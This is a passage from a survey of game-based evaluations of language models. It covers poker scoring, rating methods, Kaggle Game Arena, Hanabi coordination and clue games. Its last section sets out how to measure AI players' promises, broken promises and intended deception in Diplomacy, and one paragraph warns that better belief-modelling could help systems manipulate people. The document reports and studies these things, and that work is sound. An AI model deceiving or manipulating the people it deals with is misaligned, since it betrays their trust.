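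A model that can use a written description of an opponent's weakness may still be unable to discover the weakness by playing. The models had no memory of earlier deals, so this experiment couldn't test discovery. A tester could test it by keeping the hidden programs, letting the model play many deals in a row with a record of the earlier ones, and checking whether its efficiency rises.

A strategy that does well against an equilibrium player can lose to a weak one. In the three-card game where GPT-6 Astra kept bluffing into Llama's calls, the equilibrium strategy is to bluff with the Jack 9 times in 13. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 both worked this out, so Astra's losing bluffs had no regret by the equilibrium standard. GPT-5.4 folded the Queen to every bet. An opponent could exploit that by always bluffing, but hardly any of the other models bluffed, so folding was right. Astra finished first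 in the tournament overall but scored almost a chip per game below average in this game.

Winnings against a group of opponents depend on who is in the group. In *Game Arena* (2026), for example, Grok 4 won a lot of chips in total by beating a few opponents heavily, but it came out ahead in only three of its nine pairings.

### Nine scores from one poker table

The number of chips a model wins doesn't show which parts of its play are good. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) therefore scored seven models on nine aspects of poker, each from 0 to 1. The models played 50 tournaments of 20 hands at the same table.

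| Aspect | What the score is based on |
|---|---|
| Bet sizing | How closely bet sizes match published equilibrium references |
| Bluffing | Whether bluffs are intentional, well chosen and successful |
| Opponent reading | Differences in play against different opponents, and specific remarks about them |
| Composure | Steadiness after unlucky losses |
| Adaptability | Changes of strategy that come with higher profits |
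| Prediction | Accuracy about hand types and the chance of winning |
| Mixing | Variety of moves in similar betting positions |
| Factual accuracy | Correct statements about cards and odds |
| Position | Adjusting to the order in which players act |

Claude Opus 4.6 won by far the most chips, 15,730, but came fifth on the average of the nine scores. Grok 4 had the highest average and came second in chips. Singla and colleagues conclude that ranking the models by chips is misleading. They may be right, but the nine scores also have problems.

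Grok 4's top score for bluffing, 0.83, is based on six bluffs, four of which succeeded, but the scoring rules require at least 20 for full confidence. The mixing score groups decisions by betting round and seat but ignores the cards, so a model that always bets strong hands and folds weak ones would get credit for variety, even though anyone who knew its cards could predict its decisions. The adaptability score depends on profits, so luck affects it. The average gives all nine aspects equal weight, although a mistake in bet sizing may cost much more than a lapse in composure.

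The chip totals are uncertain too. Only Claude Opus 4.6's total is clearly above zero, and only Kimi K2's is clearly below it. With just 1,000 hands and no correction for luck, the order of the other five models is mostly unknown.

Singla and colleagues also tested memory by having three models play ten short sessions with notes from an earlier tournament and ten without, on the same random seeds. With notes, GPT-5.4's result was 115 chips per session better, while Kimi K2's was 109 worse and Claude Opus 4.6's was 43 worse. None of these differences is statistically significant (the p-values are 0.12, 0.10 and 0.09), so Singla and colleagues' explanation that GPT-5.4 uses old information well while Kimi K2 relies on it too much is a guess. A longer test with AIVAT or a similar correction could settle the question.

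### Judging a game without playing it

A player who understands a game should be able to say which side it favours. In *Evaluating Language Models’ Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge 121 board games, most of them new variants of tic-tac-toe. In one, the players need four in a row on a ten-by-ten board, and the second player places two pieces on the first turn. The models estimated the first player's expected result and how fun each game would be, without playing it. More than 450 people did the same.

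For 78 of the games, the researchers could estimate the result of perfect play, which was always a win (1), a draw (0) or a loss (−1). They counted an answer as correct if it was within 0.5 of that result.

| Judge | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A program that searches possible games | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 88% |
| o3 | 83% |
| People | 69% |
| GPT-4, answering directly | 60% |
| A program that simulates random play | 57% |

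GPT-5 was closer to perfect play than o3 but further from the human answers, because people who are new to a game misjudge it in ways that GPT-5 doesn't. A tester therefore has to decide whether to score models against the correct value or against what people would expect. There is no correct value for how fun a game is, and more advanced models didn't consistently agree better with people about it.

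These questions take little effort to ask, and the answers don't depend on luck. They also test whether a model can recognise an unfair game before it agrees to play, which a win rate doesn't measure. But all the games have open information, so the test doesn't cover hidden cards or bluffing.

A correct judgement is also weak evidence that a model can play well. Collins and colleagues could read the reasoning of some models, such as DeepSeek R1, and found that these models seldom simulated the game. They more often used other methods, such as comparing it with familiar games. A model can work out this way that the first player should win, even if it hasn't found the winning moves. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* describes a similar problem in poker, a "knowing–doing" gap in which models reason their way to one action and then choose another.

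## Ranking many players

When dozens of models play one another, a tester has to turn thousands of results into one ranking. A plain win rate isn't enough, because some models face stronger opponents than others and some pairs never meet.

### From wins to ratings

The most common method is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each player a positive strength, γ, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B).

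A program then finds the strengths that make the recorded results most likely, often counting a draw as half a win. Suppose A beats B in 70 of 100 games and B beats C in 60 of 100. A's strength is 70/30 ≈ 2.33 times B's, and B's is 60/40 = 1.5 times C's. That makes A 3.5 times as strong as C, so the model predicts that A will beat C in 3.5/4.5 ≈ 78% of their games, even if the two have never played each other.

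The 70% has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so A's true chance of beating B could plausibly be from 61% to 79%. The prediction for A against C combines the errors of both matches and has a wider range, about 66% to 86%.

Rankings usually show strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A player's Elo rating is 400 log₁₀ γ plus a constant, so A is 147 points above B and 218 above C. Only the differences matter, because adding 1,000 points to every rating doesn't change any prediction.

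### Teams and games with several players

Bradley-Terry in this form compares two players at a time. Microsoft researchers developed TrueSkill, the system used in the MindGames competition, to rate Xbox players in games with teams or many competitors. It describes each player's skill with two numbers, an estimate μ and an uncertainty σ. A team's skill is the sum of its members' skills, and the chance that team 1 beats team 2 is

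Φ((sum of μ in team 1 − sum of μ in team 2) / √(sum of σ² + β² over all players)),

where β is how much a player's performance varies from game to game and Φ turns the result into a probability. If several players or teams finish in order, TrueSkill treats the order as a series of comparisons: first beat second, second beat third, and so on.

When a team wins, players with more uncertain estimates gain more. With the usual settings, a new player starts at μ = 25 and σ ≈ 8.3. Suppose a newcomer and a veteran beat two other veterans, where all four players have μ = 25 and each veteran has σ = 1. The newcomer's estimate rises by about 4.7 points and the veteran partner's by less than 0.1, because the veteran's estimate was already nearly certain. The update doesn't account for which of them played well. Results can show this only if partners change, so a tester should mix the teams.

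Adding up players' skills also fails when the sides differ in size, as in Secret Mafia, where two players oppose four. If all six have the same well-established skill, the formula predicts that the larger side will almost certainly win, so the tester has to adjust for roles or team size.

### Cycles and the choice of opponents

A single rating per player cannot represent the cycles that occur in some games, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Suppose the favored player in each pair wins 70% of games. If each pair plays 100 games, all three players win 100 of their 200 games and receive the same rating. Bradley-Terry then predicts 50% for every pair, which is wrong by 20 percentage points.

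If a second copy of C is added and wins half its games against the first, B wins 170 of 300 games, each C wins 150, and A wins 130. B now ranks first and A last, although no player has changed and A still beats B 70% of the time. A company that enters several similar models could therefore change the order of other companies' models, even unintentionally.

The GENSTRAT tournament of Shadarevian and colleagues contains what looks like a cycle. On average, GPT-5.4 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.45 chips per game, Sonnet beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.08, and Fable beat GPT-5.4 by 0.44. But the last result comes from only 80 pairs of deals and isn't statistically significant, so the cycle may be due to chance. The higher-ranked model won in 41 of the 47 pairs of models that met, and none of the six exceptions was significant.

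Ratings can also change when new models join the pool. On Kaggle Game Arena, GPT-5.5 fell from 310.6 to 283.6 points and GPT-5.6 Sol from 243.3 to 221.8 as the pool grew from 23 to 39 models, though neither entry had changed. Plomecka and colleagues held the average rating of the 15 unchanged entries fixed, so the drops aren't just a shift of the whole scale. The order of those 15 entries was more stable than their ratings, and none moved more than one place relative to the others.

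### Wins or margins

Shadarevian and colleagues rank models by chips instead of wins. They fit

margin = α_A − α_B + error,

where the margin is A's gain minus B's gain and each model's strength, α, is in chips per game. If A wins three chips from B, the margin is six, since B also loses three. The strengths sum to zero, so a model at zero is average for this group.

| Model | Strength | 95% interval | Opponents met |
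|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | +0.52 to +0.94 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +0.55 to +0.73 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | +0.42 to +0.84 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +0.56 to +0.70 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.34 to +0.56 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | +0.24 to +0.64 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | +0.08 to +0.25 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 | 9 |

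The other four of the twelve models fall between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama. Astra's first place is uncertain. It was almost exactly even with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in direct play, and its lead comes mostly from 100 pairs of deals in which it beat Fable by an average of 0.84. Without those deals, its strength would be roughly 0.63, level with the next three models.

When the researchers counted only wins and losses, the models ranked in a somewhat different order, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two lists (1 would mean the same order). Counting wins favours models that often win small amounts. For example, a player who wins one chip in each of seven deals and loses four chips in each of three others wins 70% of the deals but ends up five chips down. The models were told to maximise expected chips, so the margin is the fairer measure here, although a few large pots can have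 a big effect on it.

Game Arena records only a win, draw or loss for each match. A poker match of 100 hands counts as a single result, whether the winner finishes one chip ahead or takes every chip. This makes it easier to combine games with different scoring systems, but it works poorly for bargaining. The two players' scores for a match always add up to one, so an agreement that's good for both can't raise both ratings.

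### Kaggle Game Arena

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data science platform that Google owns, launched Game Arena in August 2025, starting with chess. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes an all-play-all ranking, with more than a hundred matches between every pair of models. Google also held a knock-out exhibition with eight models, which didn't count towards the ranking. A knock-out is a poor way to find the best player, because a model that wins 70% of its matches against every opponent has only a 34% chance of winning the three matches needed to take the title.

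The platform added poker and Werewolf in February 2026, as announced by Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. Plomecka and colleagues later combined ten games, including chess and poker but not Werewolf, into one ranking. Their figures and Kelly's give these leaders:

| Board | Date of standings | Leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 11 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (1,648), Gemini 3.8 Flash (1,459), GPT-6 Astra (1,437) |
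| Poker | 8 October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (439), GPT-5.6 Sol (417), GPT-5.5 (412) |
| Werewolf | 22 January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Ten games combined | 11 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (424), Gemini 4 Argon (361), Claude Fable 5.2 (356) |

The chess and poker ratings aren't comparable with each other or with human ratings, because the weakest model's rating in each game is set to zero. They do show how much more often the better model wins at chess than at poker. According to the ratings, the lowest-ranked model would beat the highest-ranked in about one in 13,000 chess games but in about 7% of poker matches.

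Google's models hold the top two places in the combined ranking, and Google runs the platform. Kelly, a Google DeepMind product manager who co-wrote Plomecka's paper, describes the platform as independent. Google has published the code for the games and for the harnesses that connect models to them, so outsiders can look for unfair treatment. But the organisers still decide which games to include and how to run each model.

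Those decisions can substantially change a competitor's rating even when its model stays the same. When the organisers reran eight models with an updated harness, all eight gained between 21 and 101 points in the combined ranking. The five Claude models among them gained at least 54 points each, and the two Gemini models gained 40 and 57. These gains don't show that the earlier harness was biased.

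### Playing the matches that matter

In an all-play-all tournament, 39 models form 741 pairs, and many of the matches are between a strong model and a weak one. Plomecka and colleagues' system avoids most of these by assigning matches where the order is still uncertain. It repeatedly fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results so far and estimates q, its confidence that it has a pair in the right order. Up to q = 0.95 the pair keeps its full target number of matches. Above that, the system keeps the share

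1 − (20(q − 0.95))³

of the target. If the target is 100 matches, this leaves 78 at q = 0.98 and 48 at q = 0.99. The system normally plays each match in both seat orders with the same random seed.

As deployed, the system played 147,015 matches instead of 384,200, or 61.7% fewer, which cut the cost from about $3.8 million to about $1.4 million. Pairs of players within 40 Elo points of each other played 95.6% of their maximum number of matches, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 15.5%.

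The researchers tested the method on an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played all 6,120 scheduled games. Whenever the scheduler chose a game, they used its recorded result. The scheduler needed an average of 1,462 games and put 98.9% of pairs of models in the same order as the full tournament, compared with 97.9% when the researchers spread the same number of games evenly. The ratings were no more accurate than when games were spread evenly.

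This is good evidence for chess, but the method could miss a cycle in another game. The system's confidence that A is better than C depends partly on their results against B, so it may stop the match that would have shown that C usually beats A.

The scheduler's choice of matches can also affect the ratings. The researchers simulated removing each of the top three models and re-adding it through the scheduler, drawing match results from the fitted strengths in each game. The models ended 61 to 71 points below their original combined ratings. A model's lead over an opponent can be large in one game and small in another, and the lead implied by a single rating falls somewhere in between. Playing more matches against close opponents therefore moves a top model's rating towards the middle.

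Plomecka and colleagues also disclose a counting error. In Word Association and Coin Game, each side has two players, both run by the same model. The scheduler compared each player with both opponents and recorded four results for one match. This quadrupled the apparent evidence, so the scheduler stopped some pairs too early. The other eight games, which the error didn't affect, saved 61.9%. If every pair in the two team games had played its maximum number of matches, the total saving would have been 53.3%, so a corrected scheduler would save between 53.3% and 61.7%. The researchers estimate 58.9%. The error didn't directly affect the final ratings, because the ranking counts each match once.

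### Combining games

The combined ranking gives every game the same total weight. Bargaining has more than three times as many matches as chess and would otherwise count for proportionally more. Skills still get unequal weight, because half of the ten games are board games with open information, which gives an advantage to models that are good at those.

Plomecka and colleagues tried six other ways to combine the results. In five of them, the same four models stayed in the top four. In the sixth, which gave each category of games equal weight, GPT-5.5 overtook GPT-6 Astra for fourth place.

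An overall rating can also hide a failure in one game. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first in six games and second in two, but last of 39 models in Dots and Boxes, where players draw lines to complete squares. It wrote about 46,000 tokens per turn in that game, more than twice as many as any other model. A tester should check whether it ranks last because it plays badly or because it has trouble finishing its turns.

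### What a ranking should report

Testers should balance how often each model plays each seat or role, and the ranking should report those counts. In Werewolf, it should also give separate results for werewolves and villagers, because a model that deceives well and one that detects deception well could otherwise have the same rating.

Each rating also needs an uncertainty interval, and models that the data can't separate should share a rank. A standard check of the combined Game Arena ranking found a clear difference in only 11 of the 38 pairs of neighbouring models. The intervals cover only chance variation in the results, not the effects of using a different harness, pool of models or set of games. The tester should publish the results for every game and every pair of models, so that readers can look for cycles and try other weights.

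A ranking should list each model's settings next to its name, especially how much reasoning it was allowed. In Shadarevian and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 0.53 more chips per game at a higher reasoning setting, about twice the gap between first and sixth place in their ranking. The ranking should also give the date and the harness version, because these can also affect the results.

Reporting the cost lets readers judge whether a small lead is worth paying for. In the combined ranking, GPT-5.5 is about five points above GPT-6.1 Sol, with overlapping intervals, but costs roughly ten times as much per turn (24.8 cents against 2.4, adjusted for differences between games).

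## Measuring cooperation between players who share a goal

Ratings suit players who are trying to beat one another. When players share a goal, the result reflects how the whole team played, and someone who does well with one partner may do badly with another. Testers therefore have to choose the partners as carefully as the game. Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi. Clue-giving games such as Decrypto and Concept test similar abilities with words instead of cards.

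### Hanabi and the meaning of a hint

The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. Two to five players try to build one pile per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and see every hand except their own. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in one partner's hand, which costs one of the team's eight hint tokens.
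- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card. If it comes next in its colour, it joins the pile. If it doesn't, the team loses one of its three lives.

Each card on a pile is worth one point, so a perfect score is 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all its lives scores zero, but many researchers let it keep its points.

Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to tell players the colour and number of every card they need to play, so they have to infer more from a hint than its literal meaning.

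Suppose Anna sees that Ben holds a red 1, which the team needs, and a yellow 1, which it doesn't need because one is already on the table. If she points out his 1s, he may play the wrong one, so she points out his only red card instead. Ben learns little from the literal hint, since only three of the ten red cards in the deck are 1s. But Anna used a token on that card, and a red 3, for example, would be no use for several turns, so Ben can infer that she probably means he can play it now. Because she named the colour and not the number, he can also guess that he holds another 1 that the team doesn't need.

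Ben's reasoning works only if Anna reasons the same way. Players also use hints to protect cards, especially 5s, because the deck has only one 5 of each colour. If Anna had wanted to stop Ben from discarding a red 5, she could have given the same hint, and the team would have lost a life if he had played the card.

### Private conventions

Bard and colleagues proposed two tests, one with teams that have coordinated in advance and one with partners who have never met. The learning programs they tried did reasonably well in coordinated teams, though worse than the best hand-written programs, and were unreliable with new partners. Later programs scored about 24 points in two-player games with copies of themselves, but playing with new partners remained a problem.

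Programs that cooperate well with copies of themselves can fail with programs from other training runs, mainly because they learn private conventions. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a program that hints "blue" to tell its partner to play the leftmost card, whatever its colour. A copy of the program will respond correctly, but a program from another training run may have learned to use "red" for the same purpose, and the two will misread each other's hints.

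The equilibrium standard that testers use for two-player poker isn't enough to measure cooperation. Players in a two-player zero-sum game can follow different equilibria and still get the value of the game, but two Hanabi players who each do excellently with a copy of themselves can score almost nothing together.

Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, a Carnegie Mellon thesis, provides a clear example. These are the average scores of four programs in every pairing:

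| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 18.56 | 2.45 | 1.12 | 1.56 |
| **B** | 2.45 | 17.81 | 1.78 | 1.34 |
| **C** | 1.12 | 1.78 | 18.52 | 2.87 |
| **D** | 1.56 | 1.34 | 2.87 | 17.04 |

The programs average 18.0 on the diagonal, where each plays with a copy of itself, and 1.9 in the other pairs. Reporting only the diagonal would suggest that all four cooperate well. The average of the whole table, 5.9, still overstates how well they play with different partners by a factor of three. Mirakhor trained these four to differ from one another, so the gap is larger than a tester would usually find, but programs not trained to differ can show a similar one.

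### Choosing the partners

Researchers use four main designs:

- **Self-play:** a player's partners are copies of itself. This shows how well a team can do when its members share every habit.
- **Cross-play:** the partners come from separate training runs. They may use the same training method or different ones.
- **Unfamiliar partners:** the tester fixes a set of partners that the player has never met, such as programs that imitate recorded games.
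- **Human partners:** people play with the system directly.

High cross-play scores can also mislead when separately trained programs have learned from the same data. Mirakhor trained programs to imitate one set of expert-level recorded games. In two-player Hanabi, they averaged 22.9 with one another but 1.5 with programs built with other methods, because they had all learned the same conventions from those games.

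### Two remedies and their results

Off-belief learning is designed to prevent arbitrary conventions from forming. At level 1, a program interprets its partner's past moves as if they had been chosen at random, so a hint conveys only its literal content. At level 2, the program assumes that its partner plays like a level 1 program, so it can infer that a hint was probably about a useful card. Each later level assumes a partner from the level below. Since every training run starts from the literal meanings, separate runs tend to arrive at the same interpretations.

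*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports three-player results for off-belief learning and for Other-Play, which discourages conventions that depend on arbitrary labels such as a particular colour. Other-Play averaged 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play between training runs. Off-belief learning averaged 20.52 and 20.41 at level 1, and 23.38 and 23.02 at level 4. Level 1 scores lower than Other-Play in self-play, but later levels recover most of the difference and score almost as well in cross-play as in self-play. With a program that imitates other players, however, level 4 averaged only 13.88, against 13.10 for level 1 and 12.18 for Other-Play.

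Mirakhor's own method, BEACON, exposes a program to many conventions. It sorts recorded games into groups with similar styles of play and trains a specialist on each group, then trains one program to cooperate with all the specialists. Finally, this program trains further, partly by simulating how the game would continue with different specialists as partners. With expert-level recordings, BEACON needed 3.2 billion steps of play, compared with about 24.5 billion for off-belief learning.

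The table shows average two-player scores. SAD is an earlier method that relies on self-play. BEACON's scores with other programs are for the version that learned from expert-level games.

| Method | Copies | Same method, other runs | Other methods | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.15 | 2.14 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 11.84 | not tested |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 4.44 | 17.02 |
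| BEACON | 24.21 | 24.18 | 13.47 | 17.48 |

The four methods are almost equal in self-play, so a tester who measured only self-play would miss the differences in the other columns. BEACON is clearly the best when paired with programs from other methods. When Mirakhor paired BEACON programs that had learned from different sets of recorded games, they still averaged over 22, so their success with one another doesn't depend entirely on shared data.

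For the human column, 30 members of a board game club who didn't know Hanabi each played three games with each of three programs, in random order and with the same decks. BEACON's lead over off-belief learning was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.23), while its lead over SAD was large. The study can't show how the programs would do with experienced players, who have conventions of their own.

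Scores with other programs were a poor guide to scores with people. SAD scored higher than off-belief learning when paired with other programs, but people scored eight times as much with off-belief learning as with SAD. Some of the programs in that test had odd conventions, and a player who can't cooperate with them may still cooperate well with a person. A test of how well a system works with people should therefore include human players.

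### Language models at the table

Language models are trained on large amounts of human writing, probably including advice on Hanabi, so they might share conventions that separately trained programs lack. In the largest test so far, Ramesh and colleagues had 17 models play in teams of two, three, four and five. Each team consisted of copies of one model, and all teams of the same size played the same ten shuffles, so each model played 40 games.

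The researchers used three scaffolds, named after Sherlock Holmes characters. Two are the prompts that they also compared on Grok-3-mini: Watson, which describes only the current state of the game and what hints have directly revealed, and Sherlock, which adds lists of possible cards and strategy advice. Mycroft removes the computed lists and gives a model its own notes from the previous turn, which it has to keep up to date. The scaffolds divide the work differently:

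| Task | Watson | Sherlock | Mycroft |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the legal moves | Software | Software | Software |
| Keep track of what partners know from hints | Software | Software | Model |
| Work out what hints rule out for other cards | Nobody | Software | Model |
| Allow for cards already discarded | Model | Model | Model |
| Work out why a partner gave a hint | Model | Model | Model |

For example, if a red hint points only to Ben's second card, his first card can't be red. With Sherlock, the software records this. With Watson, the model can't work this out on a later turn because it doesn't see earlier turns. With Mycroft, the model has to notice this and write it down.

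Models that reason at length before answering generally scored above 13 with either Watson or Sherlock, and the others scored below 10. Sherlock, which gives models more help than Watson, raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini by about 2.7 points and o4-mini's by only 0.6. It lowered the scores of all but one of the models without extended reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost about 4 points.

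The researchers also tested the four strongest models with Mycroft. All four scored lower than with Sherlock: o3 by about 1.2 points, Grok-3-mini by about 2.1, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 3.7 each. With Sherlock, all players on a team read the same strategy advice, which may give them shared conventions before the game starts.

Even with Sherlock, the best models scored only 15 to 18 points, less than both specialised programs and experienced people. One kind of program that searches through possible moves scores above 23 when playing with copies of itself. R3D2, a program designed to handle different numbers of players, scores at least 20 with two to four players and about 18 with five.

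Ramesh and colleagues let teams keep their points after losing all their lives, whereas the published rules would score those games as zero. This may favour risky play. Gemini 2.5 Pro often played aggressively until it had one life left and sometimes lost that too, while Grok-3-mini consistently avoided losing lives.

The researchers tested only one pairing of different models, o4-mini and Grok-3-mini, using Mycroft. Teams made up entirely of o4-mini averaged 11.3, and teams made up entirely of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9. Replacing one o4-mini player with Grok-3-mini raised the average by about 1.7. Grok-3-mini held about a third of the seats on average, so a gain proportional to its share would have been about 1.2. The mixed teams show no sign of the collapse in scores that occurs when SAD plays with unfamiliar partners. But one pairing is too few to show that language models in general share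 conventions, and GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro lost a small Hanabi game because they interpreted a hint differently.

### Training a small model on Hanabi

Ramesh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, in two ways. Training it to imitate games played by o3 and Grok-3-mini raised its Sherlock score by only about 1 point. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded moves according to another language model's ratings, raised its score from 4.8 to 12.3 with Sherlock and from 1.7 to 8.3 with Mycroft. Its new Sherlock score was 4.2 points higher than GPT-4.1's and about 3 points lower than o4-mini's.

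The trained model also improved on tasks outside Hanabi:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group guessing, games won | 61% | 72% |
| Questions about events in a very long text | 37.2% | 43.6% |
| Following instructions, average accuracy | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| Competition mathematics, average accuracy | 48.7% | 50.0% |

In the guessing game, ten copies of a model each propose a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The copies can't communicate, and they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. The gain in this game appeared in two separate sets of 200 games, so the choice of games doesn't explain it. The changes in instruction following and mathematics are small, and the change in instruction following is well within its margin of error.

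It is less clear what the model learned. It also improved on long texts, where it had no partner, so it may have become better at tracking information in general, which could also help in group guessing. Ramesh and colleagues could have tested this by training a second copy of the model on a single-player game with the same format and a similar reward.

### Scoring what players think a hint means

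*LLM-Hanabi* bases its separate score for understanding on what both players write about each hint. The hint-giver writes down its reason and predicts how the partner will interpret it, and the partner writes down what it thinks the reason was. After the game, another language model makes two comparisons:

- The first-order score compares the partner's interpretation with the stated reason.
- The second-order score compares the hint-giver's prediction with the partner's interpretation.

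*LLM-Hanabi* scored 14 models on interpreting a partner (first-order) and on predicting how the partner will interpret a hint (second-order). In five-player games, every model had a higher first-order score than second-order score. DeepSeek R1 had the highest first-order score, 87 out of 100, but its second-order score was only 68. Across the models, the correlation with the game score was 0.76 for first-order scores and 0.58 for second-order scores. *LLM-Hanabi* concludes that the first-order skill matters more, but with only 14 models, the gap between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

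A model can understand a hint without using it well. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-8B had almost the same first-order score, about 82, but Qwen's game score was three times as high. The results use a 100-point scale, although the text gives a maximum of 25. Every minimum and maximum is a multiple of four, so DeepSeek R1's leading average of 30 probably means 7.5 cards.

The scores depend on the reasons the models write, which may not be what led them to give a hint. Two copies of the same model may also agree because they produce the same stock explanation. Pairing different models and having people check some of the judge's scores would make high agreement more convincing.

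### Clues that a partner must understand

In Decrypto, a clue has to make sense to a partner but not to an eavesdropper. An encoder and a decoder share four secret words, for example star, jazz, thunder and plane, numbered 1 to 4. Each turn, the encoder receives a three-digit code and gives one clue per digit. For 2-3-4, the clues might be "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". The decoder and an interceptor then guess the code separately, and everyone sees the correct code. The interceptor doesn't know the words but can study earlier clues. If "Zeus" and "lightning" have both stood for 3, the third word probably has to do with storms.

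The interceptor wins by guessing two codes, or if the decoder gets two wrong. The decoder's team wins by surviving eight turns. The interceptor can guess a code if the clues are too obvious, and the decoder can get it wrong if they are too obscure, so the way a team loses shows which mistake it made.

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) includes two simple programs as baselines. Each uses a table of word similarities, either GloVe or Word2Vec, to choose and interpret clues. When both partners use the same table, they can give remotely associated clues and still interpret them almost perfectly. These clues fail when the partners' tables differ. GloVe ranks "oil" as the 50th closest clue to "fire", but Word2Vec doesn't place it in the top 1,000. When clues are at least this remote, a shared table works like a private convention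 in Hanabi.

The researchers recorded ten games in which human pairs played against Llama 3.1 70B, then replaced the human decoder with a program and replayed the human clues:

| Decoder | Games won | Average turns survived |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 40% | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 with extended thinking | 17% | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 5.2 |
| GloVe | 0% | 3.1 |

The human result is based on four wins, so the exact gap is uncertain. Replaying the clues also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the encoder adapted to a human partner's guesses and couldn't respond to the model's. A live game would be a fairer test of how a person and a model cooperate.

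An interceptor can do well without reasoning about other minds. When the researchers replaced the interceptor in the human games with GloVe, which relies on simple word similarity, the human pairs won two games out of ten, the same as against Claude 3.7, although Claude guessed more codes (14 against 9).

Lupu and colleagues tested perspective-taking directly by asking the encoder to predict the interceptor's guess. The interceptor guessed the code on about 52% of turns, but every model except Llama 3.1 70B almost always predicted a correct guess, even on the first turn, when the interceptor has no information and a 1 in 24 chance of being right. The predictions seem not to account for the fact that the interceptor couldn't see the secret words. Counting correct predictions would hide this error, because a model that always predicts success is right about half the time.

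In a summary for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Lupu and colleagues compare such gaps with those of children under five. The comparison has limits, since Claude 3.7 failed the perspective test but was still the best at decoding human clues.

In Concept, one player chooses from 118 fixed clues to describe a word or phrase, and the others guess, with no opponent listening in. For example, "building", "metal" and a blue, white and red flag point to the Eiffel Tower. Gevers and Daelemans (2025), in *Do You Get the Hint?*, gave seven models the clues from about 1,100 English rounds that people had played online. People found 92% of the answers. The best model found 35% when it saw the final clues at once, and 31% when the clues arrived step by step along with people's wrong guesses.

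These figures exaggerate the gap. In the first test, models had ten guesses, and people had solved only 63% of the rounds within ten. In the second, models had as many guesses as people had needed. A model as good as the people would match or beat their number of guesses only somewhat more than half the time, so it would score far below 92%. The scoring also rejected synonyms. Even so, the models were well behind, and they often repeated answers that the prompt had already marked as wrong. In French, Dutch and Spanish, the best scores were 21%, 24% and 31%, while people found about 94%.

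### Skill or willingness

A joint score in these games is mainly evidence of skill, because a selfish player has the same reason as a generous one to give a helpful hint. A high score shows that a player can cooperate with these partners and did so when it required no sacrifice. A low score could come from poor reasoning, an unfamiliar convention or a lack of effort.

Training made Qwen3-4B better at Hanabi and at group guessing, but both games reward every player for the team's success. Neither result shows that the model became more inclined to help when helping would leave it worse off.

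Ramesh and colleagues warn that a better model of other people's beliefs could also help a system manipulate them. Decrypto gives a small example of how the same skill can serve both cooperation and competition, since Claude 3.7 was among the best both at understanding human clues and at intercepting them.

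## Measuring promises, alliances and betrayal

Unlike Hanabi, a mixed-motive game in which players can talk gives them reasons to break their word. A scorer can compare each promise with the move that follows, but this is difficult in practice because players speak vaguely, they change their plans, and a move can differ from a promise for innocent reasons.

### One promise in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players control the powers of Europe before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, which let players maintain armies and fleets, and a player wins by holding 18. Players negotiate in private, then reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can support the move of another player's unit as well as the player's own, so much of the negotiation is about who will support whom.

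Suppose Germany asks France to support a German move into Belgium. France replies, "Agreed, my army in Burgundy will support you." When the software reveals the orders, the army in Burgundy is attacking Munich, a German supply centre. Four terms help to describe what France may have done:

- A **promise** is a statement that commits a player to an action. Accepting another player's proposal counts, but "I hope we both do well" doesn't.
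- A **broken promise** is one that the player doesn't carry out, unless the recipient has released the player from it.
- An **intended deception** is a promise that the player already plans to break when making it.
- A **change of mind** is a new plan that the player forms after making the promise.

| France's plan when it replied | France's order | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Support | France kept an honest promise |
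| Attack | Support | France made an insincere promise, then changed its mind and kept it |
| Attack | Attack | France carried out an intended deception |
| Support | Attack | France changed its mind and broke its promise |

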